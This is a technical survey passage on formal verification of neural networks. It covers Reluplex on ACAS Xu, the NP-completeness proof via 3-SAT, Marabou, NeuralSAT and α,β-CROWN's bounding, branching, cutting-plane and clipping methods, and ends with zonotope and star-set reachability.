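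In the last row, every limit holds and both neurons are consistent, so the point (1, 0.5) is a counterexample. The run found it without splitting a neuron.

When no violation exists, repairs alone may never prove it, but tighter limits can help. With c = 2.5, a violation needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. Neither output can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5, which means both neurons are passing their inputs on. Then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2, too low for a violation, so robustness is proved without the solver having to consider the other three cases. On the larger ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the tightened limits determined which case applied to each of the others.

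### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Four of these were SMT solvers, which decide whether logical formulas involving arithmetic can be true. Two of the SMT solvers solved no queries, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

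The ten safety properties were much harder:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours for the solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4 | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 1 each | All proved | 89 |
| 7 | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | 1 | Violated | 11 |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 cases in about ten days of total running time. It made more than 1.5 million case splits for property 1 alone.

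Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the fault was in the property. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same disagreement, and the team expected retraining to remove it.

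Rounding error is a technical weakness in Reluplex's proofs. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks raise confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five arbitrary points and five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Three points were robust at every radius. The other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. A single radius would therefore have been misleading, and they conclude that acceptable radii have to be set separately for each point. Larger radii took much longer to check. The proof for one robust point took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1, probably because a larger box leaves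 more neurons unstable.

Katz and colleagues also described a way to check global robustness by comparing two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer restricts the inputs to a small box, and they could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### Why some networks defeat every method

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method guaranteed to find violations quickly in every such network could therefore be used to solve a large class of well-known hard problems quickly.

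The proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "p or q or not r". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a network and a property, so that some input violates the property exactly when the formula has a solution.

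Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned the idea into SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For v variables and c clauses, the network has one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. The following construction fits that description.

1. Each clause gets one neuron, which computes ReLU(1 − the sum of its terms). A negated variable r contributes 1 − r, so "p or q or not r" becomes ReLU(r − p − q). If every input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false.
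2. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons. It reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
3. Each variable x gets two neurons, which together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). The result is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive anywhere in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these results.

The query is whether some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The condition on y₂ forces each input value to be exactly 0 or 1, and the condition on y₁ then requires every clause to be true. A "sat" result therefore solves the formula, and an "unsat" result proves that it has no solution.

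The original proof has a slip in the third step. For a small number e, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(e − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + e) to be between 0 and e, which is intended to keep x close to 0 or 1. But the condition also holds at x = 0.5, where both terms are 0. The theorem still holds because the version above avoids this problem.

The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, each with 2 to 100 variables. Manino generated them so that the right answers are known in advance, which lets the benchmark test correctness as well as speed.

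NP-completeness doesn't show that trained networks are as hard as these artificial ones, and Reluplex's results on ACAS Xu suggest that many aren't.

### The same choice as a whole number

Mixed-integer programming offers another way to search through cases. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues built their exact verifier, whose MNIST results appeared earlier, on such an encoding. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A new variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records which rule the neuron follows, and four inequalities define its output h:

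h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi can then search through the cases.

Tight values for l and u make a large difference because the optimiser usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron example, where l = −2 and u = 2, this gives an upper bound of 3 on the score of B, which is better than the 4 from interval bounds but still above the true maximum of 2. With l = −1,000 and u = 1,000, the encoding is still correct, but the first bound is 1,001, which is too loose to be useful.

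Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi an encoding of this looser kind, with one very large constant for every neuron. Gurobi was fast when it could answer without splitting and timed out whenever it had to split. The loose constant may partly explain why it did worse than Reluplex. The approach is still useful when the neurons' bounds are tight, and the α,β-CROWN team still uses Tjeng and colleagues' formulation on smaller networks after computing such bounds by other means.

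### Marabou

Marabou began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own linear-programming engine, according to the 2024 paper *Marabou 2.0*. The first version could do only limited reasoning about the network as a whole. Later versions do more, including computing bounds on the neurons' values, which leaves the solver fewer cases to search. Marabou can also divide the input box into smaller boxes and check each separately. This works well for ACAS Xu, where halving all five input ranges gives 32 boxes, but it is impractical for an MNIST image, where halving the ranges of all 784 pixels would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

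Marabou accepts feed-forward networks with ReLU and many other activation functions, including curved ones, though its search may be incomplete for those. Users can state properties in Python or in VNN-LIB. The Python interface was one reason a team from Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology chose Marabou for a study of satellites, *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025).

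The study was about reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. The team's software checks a wheel's speed and friction measurements for four types of fault, each with three levels of urgency. It first condenses the measurements into histograms. Two small networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs, then use the histograms to detect two of the fault types. Ten ReLUs allow at most 1,024 cases, so Marabou could always reach a definite answer.

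Longuet and colleagues wanted to know whether measurement noise could change the diagnosis, but they had no tool that could analyse the Python code that produces the networks' input histograms. They therefore added noise to each recording ten times, computed the ten histograms, and took the smallest box that contained them all. Marabou then checked whether the network gave the same answer throughout the box, with one query for each of the three other answers.

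In one example with noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, Marabou found a histogram in the box that changed the network's classification of a fault from the lowest urgency level to the middle one. Rescaling the signal by more than 2% also changed many classifications. Removing up to half of the measurements made little difference for most classes. The results improved when the team checked only whether the network still detected a fault, whatever its urgency.

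These proofs are about the networks, and their link to the original measurements is only statistical. A box built from ten noisy copies can leave out histograms that real noise would produce, and it also contains some that no noise would produce. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that using 100 copies instead of ten widened the box by only about 2%, which suggests that the box is reasonably stable but doesn't guarantee that it contains every histogram real noise would produce.

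### NeuralSAT

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, which aims to avoid repeating failed combinations of settings. It uses clause learning, a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. When a combination leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which settings caused it and records a rule against combining them again.

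NeuralSAT gives each neuron a true-or-false variable that records whether the neuron is on (passes its input through) or off (outputs zero). Before searching, it runs two adversarial attacks in case there is an easy counterexample. It then repeats the following steps.

1. **Propagate.** If the rules learned so far leave only one possible setting for some neuron, apply it.
2. **Deduce.** Use linear programming to check that the current settings are compatible, then compute bounds on the output. If the bounds still allow a violation, switch on any neuron whose input must be positive, and switch off any whose input can't be.
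3. **Decide.** If a violation is still possible, choose an undecided neuron and guess its setting. NeuralSAT prefers neurons whose setting promises to tighten the output bounds most.
4. **Learn and backtrack.** If no violation is possible, find the settings responsible, add a rule that forbids them together, and undo the guesses back to the point where the new rule takes effect.
5. **Restart.** If the search has examined about 300 branches or lasted 50 seconds, drop all the guesses and begin again in a different order, but keep the learned rules.

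The search returns "unsat" if it is still at a dead end after undoing every guess, and "sat" if every neuron has a setting and a violation is still possible.

For the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, a run could go like this:

| Settings | Upper bound on B | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | A violation is possible, so guess that neuron 1 is off |
| Neuron 1 off | 2 | No violation, so learn that neuron 1 must be on |
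| Neuron 1 on | 3 | A violation is possible, so guess that neuron 2 is off |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 2 | No violation, so learn that neuron 2 must be on |
| Both on | 2 | No violation and no guesses left to undo: "unsat" |

Switching neuron 1 off rules out two of the four cases at once. Ordinary splitting would do equally well here, because learned rules help only in larger networks. Suppose the solver derives a rule that neurons 7 and 12 can't both be off. Whenever it later switches neuron 7 off, in any part of the search, it can immediately switch neuron 12 on. Without the rule, it might reach the same dead end thousands of times.

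Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT with and without restarts on 60 hard robustness problems for CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. It solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. They credit the combination of restarts and learned rules, but both versions learned rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came simply from trying another order. They expect that a version that forgot its rules at each restart would gain little, but they didn't test one.

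How NeuralSAT compares with Marabou depends on the size of the network. The comparison used the 2021 and 2022 competition versions of Marabou. On ACAS Xu, the 2021 version and NeuralSAT each solved 184 of 186 problems. On the larger CIFAR-10 networks, Marabou solved no problems and reported errors on every problem in one set, so the comparison there reflects supported formats as much as search. NeuralSAT, like Marabou, divides the input box on ACAS Xu, so its result there isn't good evidence for clause learning either.

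Development of NeuralSAT has continued, and Kaulen and colleagues report that it placed second in VNN-COMP 2025. Marabou didn't enter in 2025 or 2026, though a benchmark its team proposed is still in use.

### ACAS Xu in 2026

VNN-COMP checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In 2026 each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them, including property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had timed out. Each tool found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. NeuralSAT also found all 139 proofs but only 44 of the counterexamples.

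Even a tool that used its full time on every instance would have finished in six hours, while Reluplex took ten days on a slightly smaller set. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since all four of these tools ran on machines with a graphics processor. Much of the benchmark has also become easy. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, solved 92 of the 186 instances.

One response is to make the old problems harder. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but a verifier that searches through cases has more to consider. The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter instances, some made from ACAS Xu.

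## α,β-CROWN, which bounds outputs and splits hard neurons

The speed of a search through cases depends on how quickly the verifier can compute bounds that let it skip some of them. α,β-CROWN focuses mainly on computing these bounds efficiently, thousands at a time, on a graphics processor. A team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops it with collaborators elsewhere, and it has won every VNN-COMP since 2021. The name joins α-CROWN and β-CROWN, two extensions of CROWN, a bounding method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018.

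### Lines instead of ranges

CROWN belongs to a family of methods called linear bound propagation, which bound each neuron by linear functions of the network's inputs. Unlike interval bounds, these functions capture how neurons depend on shared inputs. Affine layers and ReLUs whose input can't change sign are already linear, so only unstable neurons, whose input can change sign, need approximating.

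If an unstable neuron's input z lies between l and u, two lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, which makes it the tightest linear upper bound over the range. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope α between 0 and 1.

To find an upper bound on an output, CROWN works backwards:

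1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output by a line. Outputs with a positive weight get their upper line, and outputs with a negative weight get their lower line.
3. Substitute the formula of the affine layer underneath. The sum is now in terms of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the result largest.

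In the two-neuron network, z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so each upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding them gives

B ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The input x₂ raises one neuron and lowers the other, so its effects cancel. Interval bounds don't account for this and give 4. With c = 3.5, the linear bound guarantees a margin of at least 0.5, which proves robustness where intervals fail. With c = 2.5, the guaranteed margin is −0.5, so the result is "unknown" even though the network is robust. If the radius is ε instead of 1, the linear bound on B is 3ε. For c = 2.5, linear bounds therefore prove robustness up to a radius of about 0.83, compared with 0.625 for intervals and a true limit of 1.25.

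Deeper networks take more computation, because the lines for each hidden neuron depend on its l and u. CROWN computes these ranges layer by layer with the same backward procedure before it bounds the output. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, takes the hidden ranges from interval bounds and works backwards only from the output.

### Choosing the lower slope

The upper line is fixed once l and u are known, but the lower slope α can be chosen freely. One common rule sets α to 1 when u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. But a small area doesn't guarantee a tight bound on the output, because the bound also depends on the rest of the network.

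Take the quantity ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5x₁ on the same square. A lower bound on it uses the lower line:

α(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5x₁ = (α − 0.5)x₁ + αx₂ ≥ −|α − 0.5| − α

A slope of 1 gives a bound of −1.5, while a slope of 0 gives −0.5, the true minimum, reached at (1, −1). Since l = −2 and u = 2, both slopes give relaxations of equal area, so the area rule does not favor the better one.

α-CROWN chooses slopes by gradient ascent, the method used to train networks, except that it adjusts the slopes to raise the lower bound and leaves the weights alone. In this example, starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.1, the slope goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the bound rises from −1.5 to −1.1, −0.7 and −0.5. Further steps gain nothing. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop whenever it likes without losing soundness. In a real network α-CROWN tunes the slopes of all unstable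 neurons together, and it can improve the hidden neurons' ranges in the same way.

### The limit of treating neurons separately

No choice of α improves the bound on B in the two-neuron network, because that bound uses only upper lines. No convex relaxation that handles the neurons separately can bring it below 3. At the point (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ both equal 1, so each neuron outputs 1. But the tightest convex region around a single ReLU on [−2, 2] allows any output from 1 to 1.5 at that input, and if both neurons output 1.5, B scores 3.

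Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that this limit matters in practice. They computed the best possible bounds of this kind for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These bounds closed little of the gap between the number of images that existing relaxations could prove robust and the number that attacks failed to break. Better slopes and faster solvers alone would therefore not settle most of the open cases.

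### Splitting neurons or inputs

Branch and bound overcomes the barrier because a neuron with a known sign needs no approximation. De Palma and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases. It takes a case, looks for a counterexample and computes a bound. If the bound still allows a violation, the verifier splits the case in two and adds both parts to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

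For c = 2.5, the loop visits the same cases as NeuralSAT did, and the linear formulas show where the bounds come from:

| Case | Linear bound on B | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x₁ + 2 | 3 | Split neuron 1 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3 | Split neuron 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | Proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | Proved |

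Three final cases, or leaves, cover the square, and each has a margin of at least 0.5.

In a large network, the order of splitting matters a lot. BaBSR, a widely used score, estimates how much slack a neuron's upper line adds to the output bound (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). The score multiplies this gap by the neuron's influence on the bound. Both neurons in the example have a gap of 1 and equal influence, so either could be split first.

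Like Marabou, the verifier can also split the input box. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes, with bounds on B of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, so c = 2.5 again takes three leaves. The neurons remain unstable in every box, but their ranges shrink and the lines fit better. With c = 2.1, repeatedly halving the range of x₁ takes six boxes, while splitting neurons still takes three cases. De Palma and colleagues prefer splitting neurons for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

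### Making a split count

Fixing a neuron's sign removes its approximation and also restricts the inputs. The last step of CROWN doesn't use that restriction, because it maximises over the whole box. Suppose the current case requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and the backward pass gives the bound x₁ + 0.5x₂. The maximum of this bound over the square is 1.5, at (1, 1), but that point is outside the current case because x₁ + x₂ = 2 there.

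β-CROWN adds the restriction through a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that sets how heavily the restriction counts:

x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂)

This holds throughout the case, since x₁ + x₂ is never positive there and subtracting β times it can't lower the value. Over the whole square, the right-hand side is at most |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|. This bound is 1.5 for β = 0, 1 for β = 0.25 and 0.5 for β = 0.5. The last value is the true maximum within the case, reached at (1, −1).

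As with α, every permitted β gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can tune both together. The backward pass adds a restriction on a deep neuron at that neuron's layer, then carries it back to the inputs with the rest of the bound. Once every unstable neuron has been assigned a sign, the network is linear, and the best multipliers give the exact maximum for that case. This is why MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes an interface to α,β-CROWN, describes β-CROWN as complete for networks whose only nonlinearities are piecewise linear, like ReLU. MathWorks warns that exact answers can take much more memory and time.

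When Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced *β-CROWN* in 2021, verifiers usually enforced splits by solving a linear program for every case. β-CROWN replaced those programs with operations that a graphics processor can do for many cases at once, and was up to three orders of magnitude faster on complete verification. Its bounds were also at least as tight as those of SDP-FO and took far less time to compute. SDP-FO uses semidefinite programs, which capture relations between neurons but take a lot of computation to solve. β-CROWN became a main component of the first version of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2021.

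### Cutting planes

Splitting handles one neuron at a time, and each split can double the work. Adding a cutting plane tightens the bound without creating new cases. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for everything the network can do in the cases still open, but rules out some points that the relaxation allows and the network cannot produce.

The two-neuron network shows how a solved case can supply a cut. Let a₁ and a₂ be the on-off variables of the mixed-integer encoding, which the relaxation allows to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Each neuron's output is then at most 2a. Suppose the verifier first solves the case with both neurons on, where B = 2x₁ ≤ 2. No remaining case has both neurons on, so it can add

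a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1

and then B ≤ 2a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2. That settles the three remaining cases together. NeuralSAT could learn the same fact as a rule, but the rule would do nothing until the search switched one of the neurons on. The inequality improves the bound while both neurons are still undecided.

GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, lets bound propagation use arbitrary cuts, each with a multiplier that works much like β. The cuts must be supplied, and in the experiments of Zhou, Chavez and colleagues they came from CPLEX, a commercial optimiser. BICCOS, by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), derives cuts from cases the search has already solved. It can produce hundreds of useful cuts during a search, including on networks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

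Cuts require more computation as the number of classes grows. α,β-CROWN normally bounds the margins against all other classes in one batch, but it has to apply cuts to each margin separately. A CIFAR-100 image has 99 margins and a TinyImageNet image has 199, so the extra work can be considerable.

### Curved functions

A ReLU becomes linear once the sign of its input is known, but this isn't true of curved functions such as tanh. Shi, Jin and colleagues introduced GenBaB in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025) to extend branching to tanh, sigmoid, sine and GeLU, as well as operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications inside recurrent networks and vision transformers. GenBaB can divide a neuron's range at any point s, into z ≤ s and z ≥ s, rather than only at zero.

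For example, the lowest straight line above z² on [−2, 2] is the constant 4, which is too high by 4 at z = 0. Splitting the interval at 0 gives the upper lines −2z on the left and 2z on the right, and reduces the largest error to 1. Each further halving divides the error by four but never removes it. Branching can therefore prove any property that holds with some margin, given enough time, but it can't guarantee an exact answer after finitely many splits, as it can for ReLU networks.

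GenBaB also works on calculations that are not neural networks in the ordinary sense, such as AC optimal power flow, the problem of running an electricity grid as cheaply as its physical limits allow.

### Clip-and-Verify

Every split could also narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons, which would allow tighter bounding lines, but recomputing the ranges is slow. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where a full recomputation can take 10 seconds for a single case. Implementations had therefore computed the ranges once and kept them throughout the search. Clip-and-Verify, which became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025, updates them in about 0.3 seconds in the same example. It reuses the linear formulas for the hidden neurons and repeats only the final step, over a smaller set of inputs.

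Its cheaper form, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. In the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, the first bound is B ≤ x₁ + 2. This fails to prove the property for the whole square, but it does prove it wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Only the box with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remains. There z₁ and z₂ lie in [−0.5, 2], the upper lines become 0.8(z + 0.5), and

B ≤ 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4

The verifier proves the property after computing two bounds and making no splits. Without clipping, it would have discarded the partial result from the first bound.

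Complete clipping works on the hidden neurons directly, and Zhou, Chavez and colleagues illustrate it with another small network:

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

The network's output is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and the property to verify is that the output is never negative. At first z₂ can be as high as 5, so neuron 2 is unstable. In the case z₁ ≤ 0, relaxed clipping shrinks the box to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, where z₂ is at most −19/7, about −2.7. Complete clipping maximises z₂ directly subject to z₁ ≤ 0 and gives the exact maximum, −3.

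When neuron 1 is off, neuron 2 must be off too, so the output is 0 and the property holds. In the paper's walk-through, relaxed clipping still leaves a lower bound of −2, but only because the calculation doesn't set neuron 1's output to zero, which this case allows. When neuron 1 is on, the input (2, 1) is a counterexample because its output is −1.

Complete clipping again uses a multiplier, β, to find the exact maximum. As β increases from 0, the bound on z₂ falls from 5 to 13/7 at β = 1/7 and to −3 at β = 5, then rises. The bound changes direction only where an input's coefficient becomes zero, so the method can list those points, sort them and pick the best without gradient steps. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which is fast but no longer exact.

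On one hard ACAS Xu instance, computing bounds this way took 0.0028 seconds per round of the search. Gurobi, limited to ten steps of its simplex method, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy. This difference is why α,β-CROWN avoids general-purpose solvers inside the search.

The small network also has a neuron that, when switched off, forces another off. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) exploits implications of this kind. Its method fixes a neuron tentatively, runs one α-CROWN pass to see what follows, and passes the implications to a solver for logical formulas. With this method added, α,β-CROWN proved more instances and took less time on average on all four benchmarks tested, which used image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. Trying the tentative settings took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time. The method made no difference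 to violated instances, because the PGD attack that α,β-CROWN runs first had found every counterexample before the search began.

### What each addition contributes

When the verifier splits inputs, clipping reduces the number of cases sharply, but the saving in time is smaller and sometimes negative. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested three competition benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete clipping |
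|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Neural network controllers | 142 million cases, 115 s | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Database and other computer systems | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the controllers, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases but cut the running time by only about a quarter. On the computer-systems networks, it removed half the cases but nearly doubled the running time, because tightening each neuron's bounds took longer than checking the avoided cases would have.

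The ACAS Xu totals also depend heavily on one instance, which accounts for about three quarters of the cases in the run without clipping. Complete clipping cut that instance from 5.5 million cases to 112,000, and from 19 seconds to less than 4. Another instance, which timed out without clipping, took 7 seconds with it. On the easier instances, the average number of cases halved, but the average time stayed at about one second. Clipping added only one proof on ACAS Xu and none on the other two benchmarks.

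Clipping mattered more for three problems on the stability of neural network controllers, which concern large regions of physical states instead of small balls. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN solved none of them within three days. On the larger of the two problems involving a simulated quadrotor, relaxed clipping also timed out, but complete clipping finished in 29 hours.

The same paper compares several combinations of methods on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. The figures are percentages of instances proved. Each pixel may change by up to 0.3 for the MNIST network and by up to 2/255 for the two CIFAR-10 networks in the next two rows. The last column is the paper's upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

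| Networks | β-CROWN | With CPLEX cuts (GCP-CROWN) | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| OVAL22 (CIFAR-10) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
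| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cuts helped more than clipping on the first four sets of networks, but less on the larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks. Adding clipping to BICCOS gave no improvement on two of the six sets. OVAL22 has only 30 instances, so its rise from 83.3% to 90% comes from two extra proofs.

All the methods together still leave 18.5% of CIFAR-100 instances unresolved, which is the gap between the share the verifier proved in the time allowed and the upper limit.

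### Using the tool

α,β-CROWN gets its bounds from a separate library, auto_LiRPA. A user writes the network as ordinary PyTorch code, and auto_LiRPA traverses the resulting graph of operations and derives bounds for any point in it, much as deep-learning software derives gradients. The user can choose between intervals, CROWN, α-CROWN and various mixtures, and can supply a matrix that turns class scores into margins, so that the library bounds the margins directly.

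Ladner and colleagues list convolutional, pooling, residual, recurrent and transformer layers among those the library supports. This range of layers helped α,β-CROWN take part in every VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. The library is open source under the permissive BSD-3-Clause licence, but some benchmarks also need Gurobi, which requires a separate licence.

α,β-CROWN is fast largely because it handles many cases in parallel. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, a graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once. Memory limits this parallelism. For complete clipping, the memory needed grows with the product of the number of cases in the batch, the number of neurons in the widest layer and the number of conditions. With a wide network and many splits, the user may therefore have to process fewer cases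 at a time or tighten fewer neurons.

That is one of many settings, and good values differ between problems. Users have to decide whether to split inputs or neurons, whether to use cuts, how many gradient steps to take and how large to make them. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues found that the best number of neurons to tighten depended on the benchmark. On the controller benchmark, tightening every neuron was best and cut the total time from 13.4 to 7.7 seconds. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Mix, tightening 20 neurons per layer gave 86 proofs at an average of 4.2 seconds, while tightening all of them gave 85 proofs at an average of 8.2 seconds. The choice of neurons also affected the time. With 20 per layer on CIFAR-100, picking them by the BaBSR score took an average of 24.3 seconds per instance, compared with 29.1 when picking them at random.

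Competition teams can tune such settings for each benchmark in advance, because the rules let them choose their tools' parameters before the organisers publish the final test instances. A new user with an unfamiliar network hasn't done this tuning, so competition results may overstate how well the tool performs on a first try. In the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected for the 2025 competition, NeuralSAT's developers stress that their tool ran on all its benchmarks without tuning. In *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos propose using software to choose the settings.

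## PyRAT, NNV, nnenum and CORA, which propagate sets of inputs

α,β-CROWN starts from an output and works backwards to the inputs. PyRAT, NNV, nnenum and CORA mainly work in the other direction. They push the whole set of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, and check whether the resulting set of outputs meets the forbidden region. For local robustness, that region contains every output in which a rival class ties with or beats the correct one. Researchers call this reachability analysis, because the final set contains every output the network can reach.

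### Abstract interpretation

The exact set of outputs is usually too complicated to compute. Abstract interpretation, a theory developed for analysing ordinary programs, avoids the problem by using only sets of a convenient shape. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes how it applies to networks. The verifier's designers choose a family of shapes, called an abstract domain, and replace each layer with a version that takes one such shape and returns another, large enough to contain every output the layer could produce from the first.

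Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, write the procedure compactly. If X is the input set and Lₖ is the k-th layer, the verifier computes sets H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on, such that

H₀ = X, and Lₖ(Hₖ₋₁) ⊆ Hₖ for every layer k

Each set contains all the values that can occur at that point in the network, so the property holds if the last set doesn't overlap the forbidden region. If it does overlap, the verifier has to refine its analysis or return "unknown", as with any relaxation.

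Interval bound propagation is the simplest example. Its shapes are boxes, which ignore how neurons depend on each other.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope does record such dependencies. It has a centre c and a list of generators g₁, …, gₖ, which are directions in which a point can move away from the centre:

{ c + β₁g₁ + … + βₖgₖ : −1 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1 for every i }

An affine layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. The verifier multiplies the centre and the generators by the weight matrix and adds the layer's bias vector to the centre. Neurons that depend on the same input share a factor βᵢ, so their values vary together. A neuron's range is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries.

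An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. If its input z lies between l and u, the zonotope method encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines and adds a new factor η for the position between them:

h = az + d/2 + (d/2)η, where a = u/(u − l), d = −lu/(u − l) and −1 ≤ η ≤ 1

The upper line is the one CROWN uses. The lower line has the same slope, whereas α-CROWN can choose its lower slope freely.

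Star sets add linear inequalities to this picture. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set by an anchor c, generators v₁, …, vₘ, a matrix P and a vector q:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q }

A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1. PyRAT's developers call a zonotope with further inequalities a "constrained zonotope", which is the same idea as the general case.

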